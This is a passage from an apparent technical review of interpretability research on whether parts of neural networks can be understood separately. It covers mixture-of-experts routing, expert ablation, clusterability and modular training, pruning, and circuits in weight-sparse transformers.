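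Experts share no weights. For a fixed input and fixed router weights, they are ideal blocks, because no expert's output depends on another's and the layer's output is the sum of the experts' outputs. They affect one another only when the router weights or the input change.

Models compute router weights in two ways, as Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 apply a softmax to all the experts' scores and use the selected experts' probabilities as weights, so the weights sum to less than one. Granite and Qwen3 rescale those probabilities to sum to one. Under the first rule, an unselected expert's score still affects the selected experts' weights, because it is in the softmax denominator. Under the second, it has no effect until it is high enough for the expert to be selected.

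At that point the effect is abrupt. Take four experts with scores of 2, 1.1, z and 0, where k = 2 and the weights sum to one:

| Score z of expert 3 | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | Weight of expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 1.09 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 1.11 | 0.709 | 0 | 0.291 |

Raising z from 1.00 to 1.09 has no effect, but raising it by another 0.02 replaces all of expert 2's contribution with expert 3's. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues show that the layer's output varies smoothly while the set of selected experts stays the same and jumps where scores tie at the cutoff. They also prove that a randomly drifting input almost surely reaches such a boundary eventually, and that the first one it reaches is a tie between just two experts. How soon this happens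 depends on the gap between the k-th score and the next. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that a small error that leaves the selection unchanged when this gap is wide can change it when the gap is narrow.

The router usually takes the whole residual stream as input, so a change to any block of channels can change the routing. Even if a small change to one block has no effect on the routing, a somewhat larger one might.

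Near-ties are common in practice. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. The weights were identical, and rounding alone changed about 10% of router decisions and gave 94% of tokens a different expert in at least one layer. Most of these switches must have had little effect, because the output probabilities stayed close. Their KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts. But tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the smaller model.

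When Ma and colleagues recorded the experts selected in the first system and reused them in the second, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so switching experts had caused most of the excess divergence. Like freezing an attention pattern, reusing the selection lets a researcher separate the effect of switching experts from other effects.

A different router can also remove the jumps. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces top-k selection with a ReLU, so an expert's weight falls gradually to zero before the expert switches off. Each weight then depends only on that expert's own score, which removes competition between experts much as sigmoid attention removes it between positions.

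### When an expert is full

Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process, to spread the work evenly across processors. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives the limit as C = γN̄, where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a chosen factor. With eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and γ = 1, each expert accepts two tokens. If three tokens score highest for expert 1, the third passes through the layer with its stream unchanged. If the first token were changed so that it went to another expert, expert 1 would process the third. The third token's result therefore depends on the first, even if no attention head connects them.

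*OpenMoE* (2024) describes how a text with many line breaks can fill the expert that handles them, leaving no room for later tokens. Even unrelated texts can affect each other, because some implementations fill the experts in order across a whole batch of inputs, as in the algorithm in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024). Without mixture-of-experts layers, one input in a batch cannot affect the computations of another, according to *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024).

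In another design, expert-choice routing, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, so tokens compete directly for places. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that with hundreds of experts that each take very few tokens, this left more than 40% to 50% of tokens unprocessed in some layers. Systems without a capacity limit avoid this kind of coupling.

### Back in the residual stream

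After each layer, the experts' outputs are mixed in the residual stream, where they can affect every later router and expert. Removing an expert can therefore change which experts run in deeper layers, even if the routers in those layers are unchanged, as *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) notes.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Removing three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 70.2 to 55.0. Removing random experts instead gave an average of 70.4. In DeepSeek-R1, removing 10 of 15,677 experts cut the average on five reasoning benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8.

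These "super experts" produce the very large channel values that affect normalization throughout a model. Removing all three from Qwen3 eliminated those values, and the attention sinks that depend on them collapsed. No weight connects a later attention layer to the three experts, so someone studying that layer by itself could miss that its attention pattern depends on them.

### Do experts specialize?

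Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make the strongest case for treating experts as modules in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX commands, from a few neurons at a time. One neuron was often enough in mixture-of-experts models, while ordinary MLPs usually needed several. The difference was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. They then had a language model write a one-sentence label for every expert in 14 layers of three models. When another language model used the labels to predict which passages would activate an expert, most labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8. Many experts had narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

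Herbst and colleagues tested the labels by writing prompts to match 30 experts in OLMoE. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, and it was not selected on 80% of prompts written for other experts. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, so a randomly chosen expert would be inactive 87.5% of the time. The results on matching prompts are more informative. But the labels came from the 20 passages where each expert had its largest effect, so even a good label may leave out much of what the expert does elsewhere.

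*RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that this is typical, with each expert handling a scattered collection of very narrow topics instead of one broad domain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the hidden states, which does not necessarily match subject matter. Some experts are also used for almost everything. In *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), groups of two to five experts received up to 70.5% of the total routing weight, whatever the domain.

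Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, help to reconcile these findings by measuring individual neurons. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on a given kind of text, such as mathematics or medicine. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Of the neurons selected for only one kind of text, 66% to 83% were in 13% to 23% of the experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text. An expert can therefore hold many of the neurons specific to a domain without being a module for it, and the boundaries between experts don't match those between functions.

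Interventions show that the choice of expert affects the output. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, raised the router scores of chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they routed a colon in Python code through the experts that usually process colons in clock times, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. With random experts, the share was 2%. Experts associated with religion made religious words about seven times as likely as random experts did, but the generated text hardly changed.

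The size of the effect depended on the router weight. Forcing in the religion experts at a weight of 0.42, which is typical for a top-ranked expert, made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unaltered model, but a weight of 0.125 had no effect. This fits the formula, in which each expert's output is multiplied by a weight that depends on all the selected experts.

### Removing experts

Removing an expert has a precise effect in a few cases. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert lowered the model's probability for time-related outputs by 33.7%, and blocking another lowered it for geography by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect. In two other categories, blocking the chosen expert had almost no effect because the router rarely selected it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual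 Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts behind individual facts. With those experts disabled, GLM-4.5-Air could not answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, but it could still answer the rest in at least one.

Other models tolerate the removal of many experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 with almost no decline in code generation performance. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed seven of the eight active experts in a single layer of OLMoE, for one token at a time. The average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers they tested. It rose by 0.431 nats in the last layer, mostly because of a minority of tokens. Common statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert, did not predict which removals would matter.

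These results show redundancy, which is different from separability. A component may seem unimportant only because other components can take over its function, as GPT-2's backup heads do.

The result also depends on what happens to the remaining experts' weights. Cheng and colleagues disabled the least active half of the experts in five models and compared four ways of doing it. The first two columns after the original perplexity select replacements for the missing experts, and the last two do not:

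| Model | Original | Replacements, usual weight rule | Replacements, raw probabilities | Remaining weights kept | Remaining weights rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 233 | 352 | 799 | 16,073 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 45 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 258,622 |
| Granite 3B | 7.9 | 44 | 10,302 | 113 | 74 |
| Granite 1B | 9.2 | 73 | 4,096 | 256 | 187 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 112 | 11.2 | 11.5 |

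In the last two columns, the same experts are missing and the router follows the same procedure, but DeepSeek's perplexity differs by a factor of 15,000 because its router weights normally sum to less than one. If the remaining weights sum to 0.2, for example, rescaling them to one makes the experts' combined output five times as large relative to the rest of the stream. The Granite and Qwen3 models have weights that normally sum to one, so using raw probabilities does the most damage to them by making the output too small. The damage measured in a removal experiment can therefore come more from a change of scale than from the loss of what the experts computed.

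### Training experts to work in groups

Training can make experts more independent. *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains them separately on different datasets and then joins them with a router. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains all the experts together but restricts each document to a limited pool. The pool consists of the experts with the highest average router probability over the document's tokens, so nobody has to label the documents by subject. The pool's size varies at random so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

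Wang and colleagues compared this model with a standard one that had the same architecture (128 experts, of which 8 run per token) and the same trillion tokens of training data. For each subject area in a set of knowledge tests, they kept only the most relevant experts:

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, standard model | Drop in accuracy, EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
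| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

With all experts available, EMO matched the standard model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) but did slightly worse on text-generation tasks (57.9 against 59.7) and school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%). Neither model has weights connecting its experts, so the difference in how well a group of experts works alone must come from what the experts and the router learned.

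EMO's groups are still not fully independent. When Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model, the full model improved but did not perform as well as the group alone.

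## Do networks trained or pruned towards block structure have separable modules?

Most of the trained models discussed so far have dense weights. Several research groups have also studied networks whose weights form blocks, either as a by-product of pruning or because training rewarded block structure.

In 2021, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 units on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They pruned 90% of the weights and divided the units into 12 groups by spectral clustering. Unless training included a penalty on large weights, the networks were reliably more clusterable than 98% of their shuffled copies. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, gave similar results without pruning. Filan and colleagues concluded that clusterability is common, "giving hope that networks are also in some sense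 modular".

However, pruned small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and no MLP passed the test when the researchers divided its neurons into two groups instead of 12.

### More clusterable than chance, but far from separate

A network can beat its shuffled copies and still have a great deal of weight between groups. Filan and colleagues point out that the normalized cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary. Applied to their pruned MLPs, this gives:

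| Training data | Dropout | Weight leaving, 4 groups (shuffled copies) | Weight leaving, 10 groups (shuffled copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 50% (51%) | 71% (74%) |
| MNIST | Yes | 46% (51%) | 67% (74%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 47% (50%) | 70% (73%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 43% (50%) | 65% (73%) |

Even in the most clusterable case, 43% of a group's weight leads out of the group. Plain MLPs have no residual stream, attention or gating, so one group can affect another only through these outgoing weights. The scores do not measure isolation, additivity or specialization.

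Filan and colleagues looked for a link to function by changing the task. They placed two digits side by side in one image. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other they were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. Networks trained on the second version had a larger advantage over their shuffled copies, but their normalized cut was no lower. The task seems to have affected how the weights were arranged without reducing how much weight crossed between groups.

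Measurements of the clusterability score C support the same conclusion. Golechha and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had C = 0.6 with two blocks, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. The language model Pythia-70M also scored 0.60 with two blocks, but with four it scored 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance.

### Two modules with few connections between them

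Béna and Goodman built networks in which they could set the amount of block structure exactly. Each network has two recurrent modules of 25 units, and each module receives an image of one digit. The units inside a module are fully connected, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exist. Newman's modularity score is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two unconnected modules. To solve the task, each module must recognize its own digit, and the answer also depends on whether the two digits are both odd, both even or mixed. In principle, the modules need to exchange only one bit.

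Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- They froze the trained network and trained a separate probe to identify each digit from each module's activity.
- They trained one readout on both modules together, then ablated one module and measured the loss in performance.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar each module's activity remained.

All three measures rose sharply only when Q came close to 0.5. At Q above 0.4, which the paper describes as very modular, specialization was still weak. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. If all the connections were equally strong, the clusterability C would be 0.9. Even with C that high, 69 connections can carry far more than one bit, and the task does not penalize extra communication.

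In the preprint, first posted in 2021, Béna and Goodman present the experiment as a test of whether structural modularity is sufficient for specialization. They conclude that it generally is not sufficient, except at extreme levels.

The probe results are also evidence about isolation. Each module receives only its own digit, so any information it holds about the other digit must have come through the few remaining weights between the modules. Block structure can therefore fail to isolate modules even without the coupling routes specific to transformers. The study does not test additivity.

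Across different designs, specialization was stronger when the modules were small, when there were few connections between them, and when their outputs had to pass through a narrow layer of five units. It was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because recognizing one digit then made it easier to predict the other.

Specialization also fell substantially when both modules received both digits. Module size then mattered most, because the modules specialized only when one was too small to recognize both digits by itself. With larger modules, cutting the connections would leave two isolated parts that can each recognize both digits. A network can therefore fail a test of specialization even though its blocks are separable.

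These networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so they provide a counterexample but say little about typical networks.

### Rewarding block structure during training

If ordinary training leaves too much weight between groups, researchers can add a penalty to reduce it. Filan and colleagues tried this on a small MLP by penalizing eigenvalues of the weight graph that are low when the graph divides easily. In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the share of weight leaving a group from about 59% to 46%, while test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

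Golechha and colleagues reward the score C directly. They minimize

L = L_CE − λC,

where L_CE is the usual prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the reward. The blocks are equal, contiguous runs of units fixed before training, usually four per matrix. Choosing the blocks with a clustering algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

The method is very effective at producing block-sparse weights. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised Pythia-70M's score with four blocks from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 solved its task completely with every component fully clustered.

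Golechha and colleagues used two interventions to find out what the blocks do. In the "on" test, they set every block except one to zero to see whether that block is sufficient for a prediction. In the "off" test, they set only that block to zero to see whether it is necessary. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another could recognize ships almost by itself.

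Blocks in the ordinary network also showed this apparent specialization in particular classes. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, the blocks did not specialize by topic with or without the clusterability reward, and the clustered model performed worse.

The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. With only one block of layer 5 active, the clustered model got about 80% of the samples wrong, whichever block it was, and did worse than the ordinary model. The paper also contains two opposite interpretations of a chart of a related measurement. According to the main text, only one or two blocks can make most predictions alone in the clustered model, compared with three or four in the ordinary one. According to the appendix, three of the four blocks can each make many of the predictions alone in the clustered model, while many predictions in the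 ordinary model need several blocks together. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the measurement is not evidence for or against specialization.

The on and off tests come close to measuring additivity. For block i and everything else, the mixed difference is

F(all blocks) − F(all but i) − F(only i) + F(none).

The off test gives the second term and the on test gives the third. But Golechha and colleagues report accuracies instead of logits, and accuracy can stay the same when a logit changes a lot, or change sharply when a logit changes slightly. Their experiments therefore test specialization, but not additivity or isolation.

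#### Smaller circuits

One result did favour the clustered CIFAR-10 network. For each class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to the prediction, then counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. These circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one.

Deleting the weights between blocks cannot explain this directly, because they make up about 1% of the network's 271,424 parameters. A 64 × 64 matrix with four blocks has 3,072 such weights (the paper gives 1,024, which is the number inside the blocks). The reward must therefore have changed how the rest of the network computes its answers.

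A smaller circuit has fewer connections to examine, but it may still depend on the state of units outside it. Its size therefore does not measure separability.

#### What the reward left connected

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the reward applied only to the MLPs' input and output matrices. The attention matrices and the embedding stayed dense, and LayerNorm still divided every channel by a shared scale. Even with C = 1 in every MLP, a change in one block could reach all the others at the next attention layer. The experiments cannot show which of these routes mattered, or whether the blocks would have separated without them.

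In the CIFAR-10 network, every block can obtain the same information because the clustered matrix receives input from a layer with access to the whole image. This resembles Béna and Goodman's networks in which both modules receive both digits, where specialization was also much weaker.

The modular-addition transformer would have been a better test of separability, because it had no LayerNorm and the researchers had clustered all its components. They found signs that it had learned the same algorithm that ordinary transformers learn for this task, but they did not report whether its blocks could be understood separately.

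An earlier version of the paper was more optimistic that modular training would help interpretability. The current version concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected" and suggests that the blocks may be at the wrong level of detail.

### Pruning a vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning a transformer's weights makes its decisions simpler. Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. The pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Zhang then trained the pruned models further to recover accuracy, either on the correct labels or by having them imitate the original model. An unpruned control model had the same extra training on labels.

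To measure modularity, Zhang divided each MLP's weight graph into 12 groups and subtracted the graph's normalized cut from the average for shuffled copies. A larger gap means the graph is more modular relative to chance. Pruning 70% of the weights raised the gap from 0.27 to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03. Extra training without pruning left it at 0.27.

These increases are small when averaged over the groups. With 12 groups, a gap of 0.54 means that the share of weight leaving a group is on average 4.5 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies, and the gap of 1.03 means it is about 9 points lower. Some of the gain may also come from very small groups, because the normalized cut counts all groups equally. Groups with less than 1% of the nodes made up 20% of groups in the original model and about 40% in the pruned ones.

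#### Comparing circuits fairly

Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. The model has 74,160 nodes in this analysis, including the attention heads' queries, keys and values, the MLPs' hidden units, and the LayerNorms' outputs. A learned mask keeps as few nodes as possible while preserving the model's decision about whether an image belongs to the class, and sets the remaining nodes to their average values.

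A circuit can be smaller because it reproduces its model's decisions less faithfully. For each class, Zhang therefore trimmed the circuits of all the models to the same fidelity, measured with Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance).

| Model (recovered on labels) | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size, % of nodes | Circuit weights, % of those left in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0 | 22.8 |
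| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8 | 24.2 |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8 | 24.9 |

The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points across the four models pruned with Wanda. They contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the original circuits, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere.

The circuits of different classes did not become more separate either. In the original model, 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits. At 90% pruning, this shared core made up 3.11% of the nodes, and it was also about 11% larger relative to the size of the circuits.

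A further experiment is evidence that circuits found in this way are not arbitrary sets of nodes. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without any recovery, then restored only the pruned weights inside a class's original circuit, a few percent of the total. This reversed 93% of the damage to the model's log-probability for the correct class, summed over classes. In a stricter comparison that matched the restored weights by layer and pruning score, restoring weights inside the circuit reversed 94% of the damage, while restoring weights outside it reversed 8%.

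#### The LayerNorm clamp

Removing nodes lets LayerNorm amplify the remaining ones, as in Rushing and Nanda's ablations, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang trained circuits without correcting for this, then froze LayerNorm at the full model's scale. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points for circuits in the original model and by 11.3 points for those in the 90% pruned model, so rescaling had helped the original model's circuits more.

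Freezing the scale during the search for circuits caused numerical failures, and nine circuits shrank to nothing. Zhang instead used a clamp, dividing by

max(s_clean, s),

where s_clean is the scale in the full model and s is the scale with nodes removed. The clamp prevents amplification but still lets LayerNorm shrink a vector that has become too long.

This choice affects the comparison. In a check on 20 classes, the circuits in the models that imitated the original were larger than the original's by 0.77 points at 70% pruning and 0.29 points at 90%. Without the clamp, they were smaller by 0.18 and 2.32 points. Only the 0.77-point increase was clearly different from zero.

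Other choices also affected the size of the difference. Showing the training images in class order instead of shuffled order widened it for the 90% pruned model from 1.5 to 6.1 points. Replacing removed nodes with their values on other images, instead of their averages, left no clear difference at 90% pruning. The safest conclusion is that pruning did not make the circuits smaller, since the finding that they grew slightly depends more on the method.

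Zhang measures circuit size and tests specialization by checking whether different classes use different nodes. The study does not test isolation, because each circuit runs inside its model and takes its minimum LayerNorm scale from the full run. Zhang notes that normalization can distort the measurement, but does not determine why the circuits failed to shrink.

Zhang hypothesizes that this is because pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. Training with sparse weights from the start might organize the computation differently, and some language models trained this way do have much smaller circuits.

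#### Other measures of simplicity

Zhang also compared individual neurons, the features found by sparse autoencoders, and attribution maps, which mark the pixels that drive a prediction. None was simpler overall than in the original model. On most of these measures, the extra training changed the model at least as much as pruning 70% of the weights did. In the last layer, for example, a neuron's ability to distinguish a class from others fell from 0.853 to 0.773 in the control model, which had the extra training alone, and was 0.791 with pruning as well, so pruning can't account for the whole decline.

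The pruned models were also more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned models kept about half, and the 90% pruned models kept almost none. Pruning seems to have removed spare capacity and made the models rely more on the remaining nodes.

### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun take the opposite approach in a method published in August 2026. They leave the weights unconstrained and train groups of neurons to respond to different inputs. In their main experiment, they divide a hidden layer of 512 units into four modules. For each image, the module with the largest overall activity stays on and the other three output zero.

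An added training term, which does not use the image labels, rewards a clear winning module for each image and equal use of the modules across a batch. Without the second reward, one module could win every time. The modules also compete for units, and a unit near a boundary can belong partly to two modules, so the modules are not strictly separate blocks.

The researchers measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning module. This is how much knowing the module reveals about the class, with a maximum of 1.39 for four equally used modules. For networks without routing, they counted the most active quarter of the layer as the winner. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the results were:

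| Training method | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability reward | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition between modules | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Rewarding block structure in the weights hardly changed the link between modules and classes, which supports Golechha and colleagues' negative result. Competition made that link 18 times as strong as it was under ordinary training, and images of related classes, such as different kinds of dog, tended to activate the same module.

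Ablations give weaker support. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, removed that module, and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on all others. In the second hidden layer, the losses were 22.4 and 11.4 points, a gap of 11.0. In an ordinary network cut into four arbitrary parts, the gap was 10.6. The difference between the methods was clear only in the third layer, where the gaps were 18.2 and 6.8. Removing a module also reduced accuracy on classes assigned to other modules, so the modules' functions were far from fully separate.

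#### Specialized modules that do not work together

The competition itself couples the modules, because a slight change in one can switch another off, as with the routers in mixture-of-experts models.

The networks also perform worse when all the modules run together:

| Layers divided into modules | Ordinary network | One module active per layer | All modules active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 57.9% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
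| Third | 58.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Second and third | 58.1% | 59.4% | 36.2% |

During training, later layers received the output of only one module at a time, so they had no chance to learn to combine several. The fall in accuracy to 36.2% is a reason not to assume that specialized modules contribute additively, although accuracy alone cannot measure the interaction between them.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept every module active during training but still rewarded a clear winner. The winning module again revealed a good deal about the class, but the network performed poorly when only that module ran. The modules had specialized but still relied on one another. An interpretability researcher could therefore correctly label the modules by the classes they respond to and still misunderstand how the network reaches its answers.

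These experiments test specialization but do not measure isolation or additivity, although the routing rule makes one coupling route explicit. They divide at most three layers of fairly small image models.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* also trains for function directly. Its recurrent networks have two preset groups of units, and the training penalizes information that the groups share. Without the penalty, units responded to a mixture of the memory task's two independent parts. With it, the groups took on different functions before the connections between them became more modular, so block structure in these networks' weights did not cause the specialization.

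## Can the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers be understood on their own?

Zhang pruned a network already trained with dense weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed sparsity during training. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels, and all learned to predict Python code.

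The weights in these models are sparse but not block-sparse. The zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix, and nothing in the training encourages the remaining weights to form groups. The models are still relevant because studying them also involves inferring from missing weights that a part can be understood on its own. If missing weights were enough to separate the parts of a network, the separation should be easy to see in a model where each unit has only a few connections.

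A post about this work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. That is true of interactions that pass through weights, but units in these models can also affect each other through normalization and softmax attention. The models add another route with AbsTopK, a function that makes activations sparse by keeping the largest quarter of the values at several points in each layer and setting the rest to zero. One unit can therefore switch off because unrelated units became larger, much as a router drops an expert when another scores higher.

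Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would turn zeros in the residual stream into non-zero values. Folding that subtraction into the next weight matrix would also fill in many of the matrix's zeros. RMSNorm still divides all channels by a shared scale, so it removes only part of the coupling. Some of the models also have a built-in attention sink in each head, which made the attention circuits cleaner and hardly changed the loss.

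### Small circuits for 20 tasks

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A learned mask selects the nodes to keep, and the others stay fixed at their average activation on the training data. The circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

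Measured by number of edges, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with the same pretraining loss. This measure favors sparse models because the search removes nodes and then counts every non-zero weight between the remaining ones. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps only a few in a sparse one. But a later replication counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks.

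Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. Fixing only the circuit's nodes at their average values, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance. The sufficiency and necessity tests together resemble the on and off tests of Golechha and colleagues. They likewise don't establish whether the effects are additive, because Gao and colleagues measured losses instead of logits and rescaled the logits after pruning.

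Neither test shows that a circuit is isolated from the rest of the network. Fixing everything else at its average shows how the circuit behaves in only one state of the network around it. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method for checking explanations of networks, requires a circuit to keep working when the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs. Gao and colleagues found this condition much harder to satisfy in early experiments. They argue that using averages does little harm, since unrealistic values should damage a circuit more often than they help it. But the difficulty of satisfying causal scrubbing suggests that ordinary variation elsewhere in the network affects these circuits.

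The circuit for closing strings is one of the simplest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, so even for this simple circuit, the explanation leaves out most of the components' connections.

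### Counting brackets by averaging

The bracket-counting circuit is a better test, because it shows what a clear explanation of a circuit can and cannot guarantee. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

- The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A value channel of head 125, in layer 2, adds them up to form an "open bracket" signal.
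- Head 125 has nearly zero queries and constant keys, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is therefore the average of the signal over the whole context, and it writes this average to channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth.
- Head 80, in layer 4, uses the depth as its query. It has a strong attention sink, so it attends to real tokens only when the depth is high enough. It then writes to a channel that makes the model close two brackets.

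A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let the signal be 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Let head 80's score be 100 times the average, competing with a sink score of 15:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Head 80's weight on the list | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.993 | Two |
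| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.007 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.993 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the model to close two brackets after a flat list. When a nested list was very long, the full, unpruned model closed only one, and the errors followed the activity of channel 1249. This second failure, which they call context dilution, also occurred in dense models of similar capability, so it is not specific to sparse weights.

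Successful predictions about unfamiliar inputs are strong evidence that the explanation is right. They also show that the circuit depends on its surroundings. Every extra token takes some of head 125's attention away from the brackets, even if no weight in the circuit responds to its content. In the simplified version, a second bracket raises the average by 0.10 in a context of 10 tokens but by only 0.05 in a context of 20, a mixed difference of −0.05.

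The shared normalization scale should affect this circuit too, because the circuit stores depth as the size of a channel's value and compares it with a threshold. If activity elsewhere in the stream made the scale 50% larger, the nested list's depth value would shrink from 0.20 to 0.13 and head 80's weight would fall from 0.993 to 0.16. Neither attack tests this effect separately.

The published circuit is also simpler than the computation in the model. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that have another 1,217 edges. In the full model, layer 3 also writes to the depth channel and amplifies what layer 2 wrote. The researchers removed layer 3's contribution and enlarged layer 2's to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked that layer 3's contribution was redundant. Replacing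 it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004.

Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They could understand the circuit once they had found it because the weights were sparse, but the weights alone did not distinguish it from the rest of the network. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability.

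### A replication with unfaithful circuits

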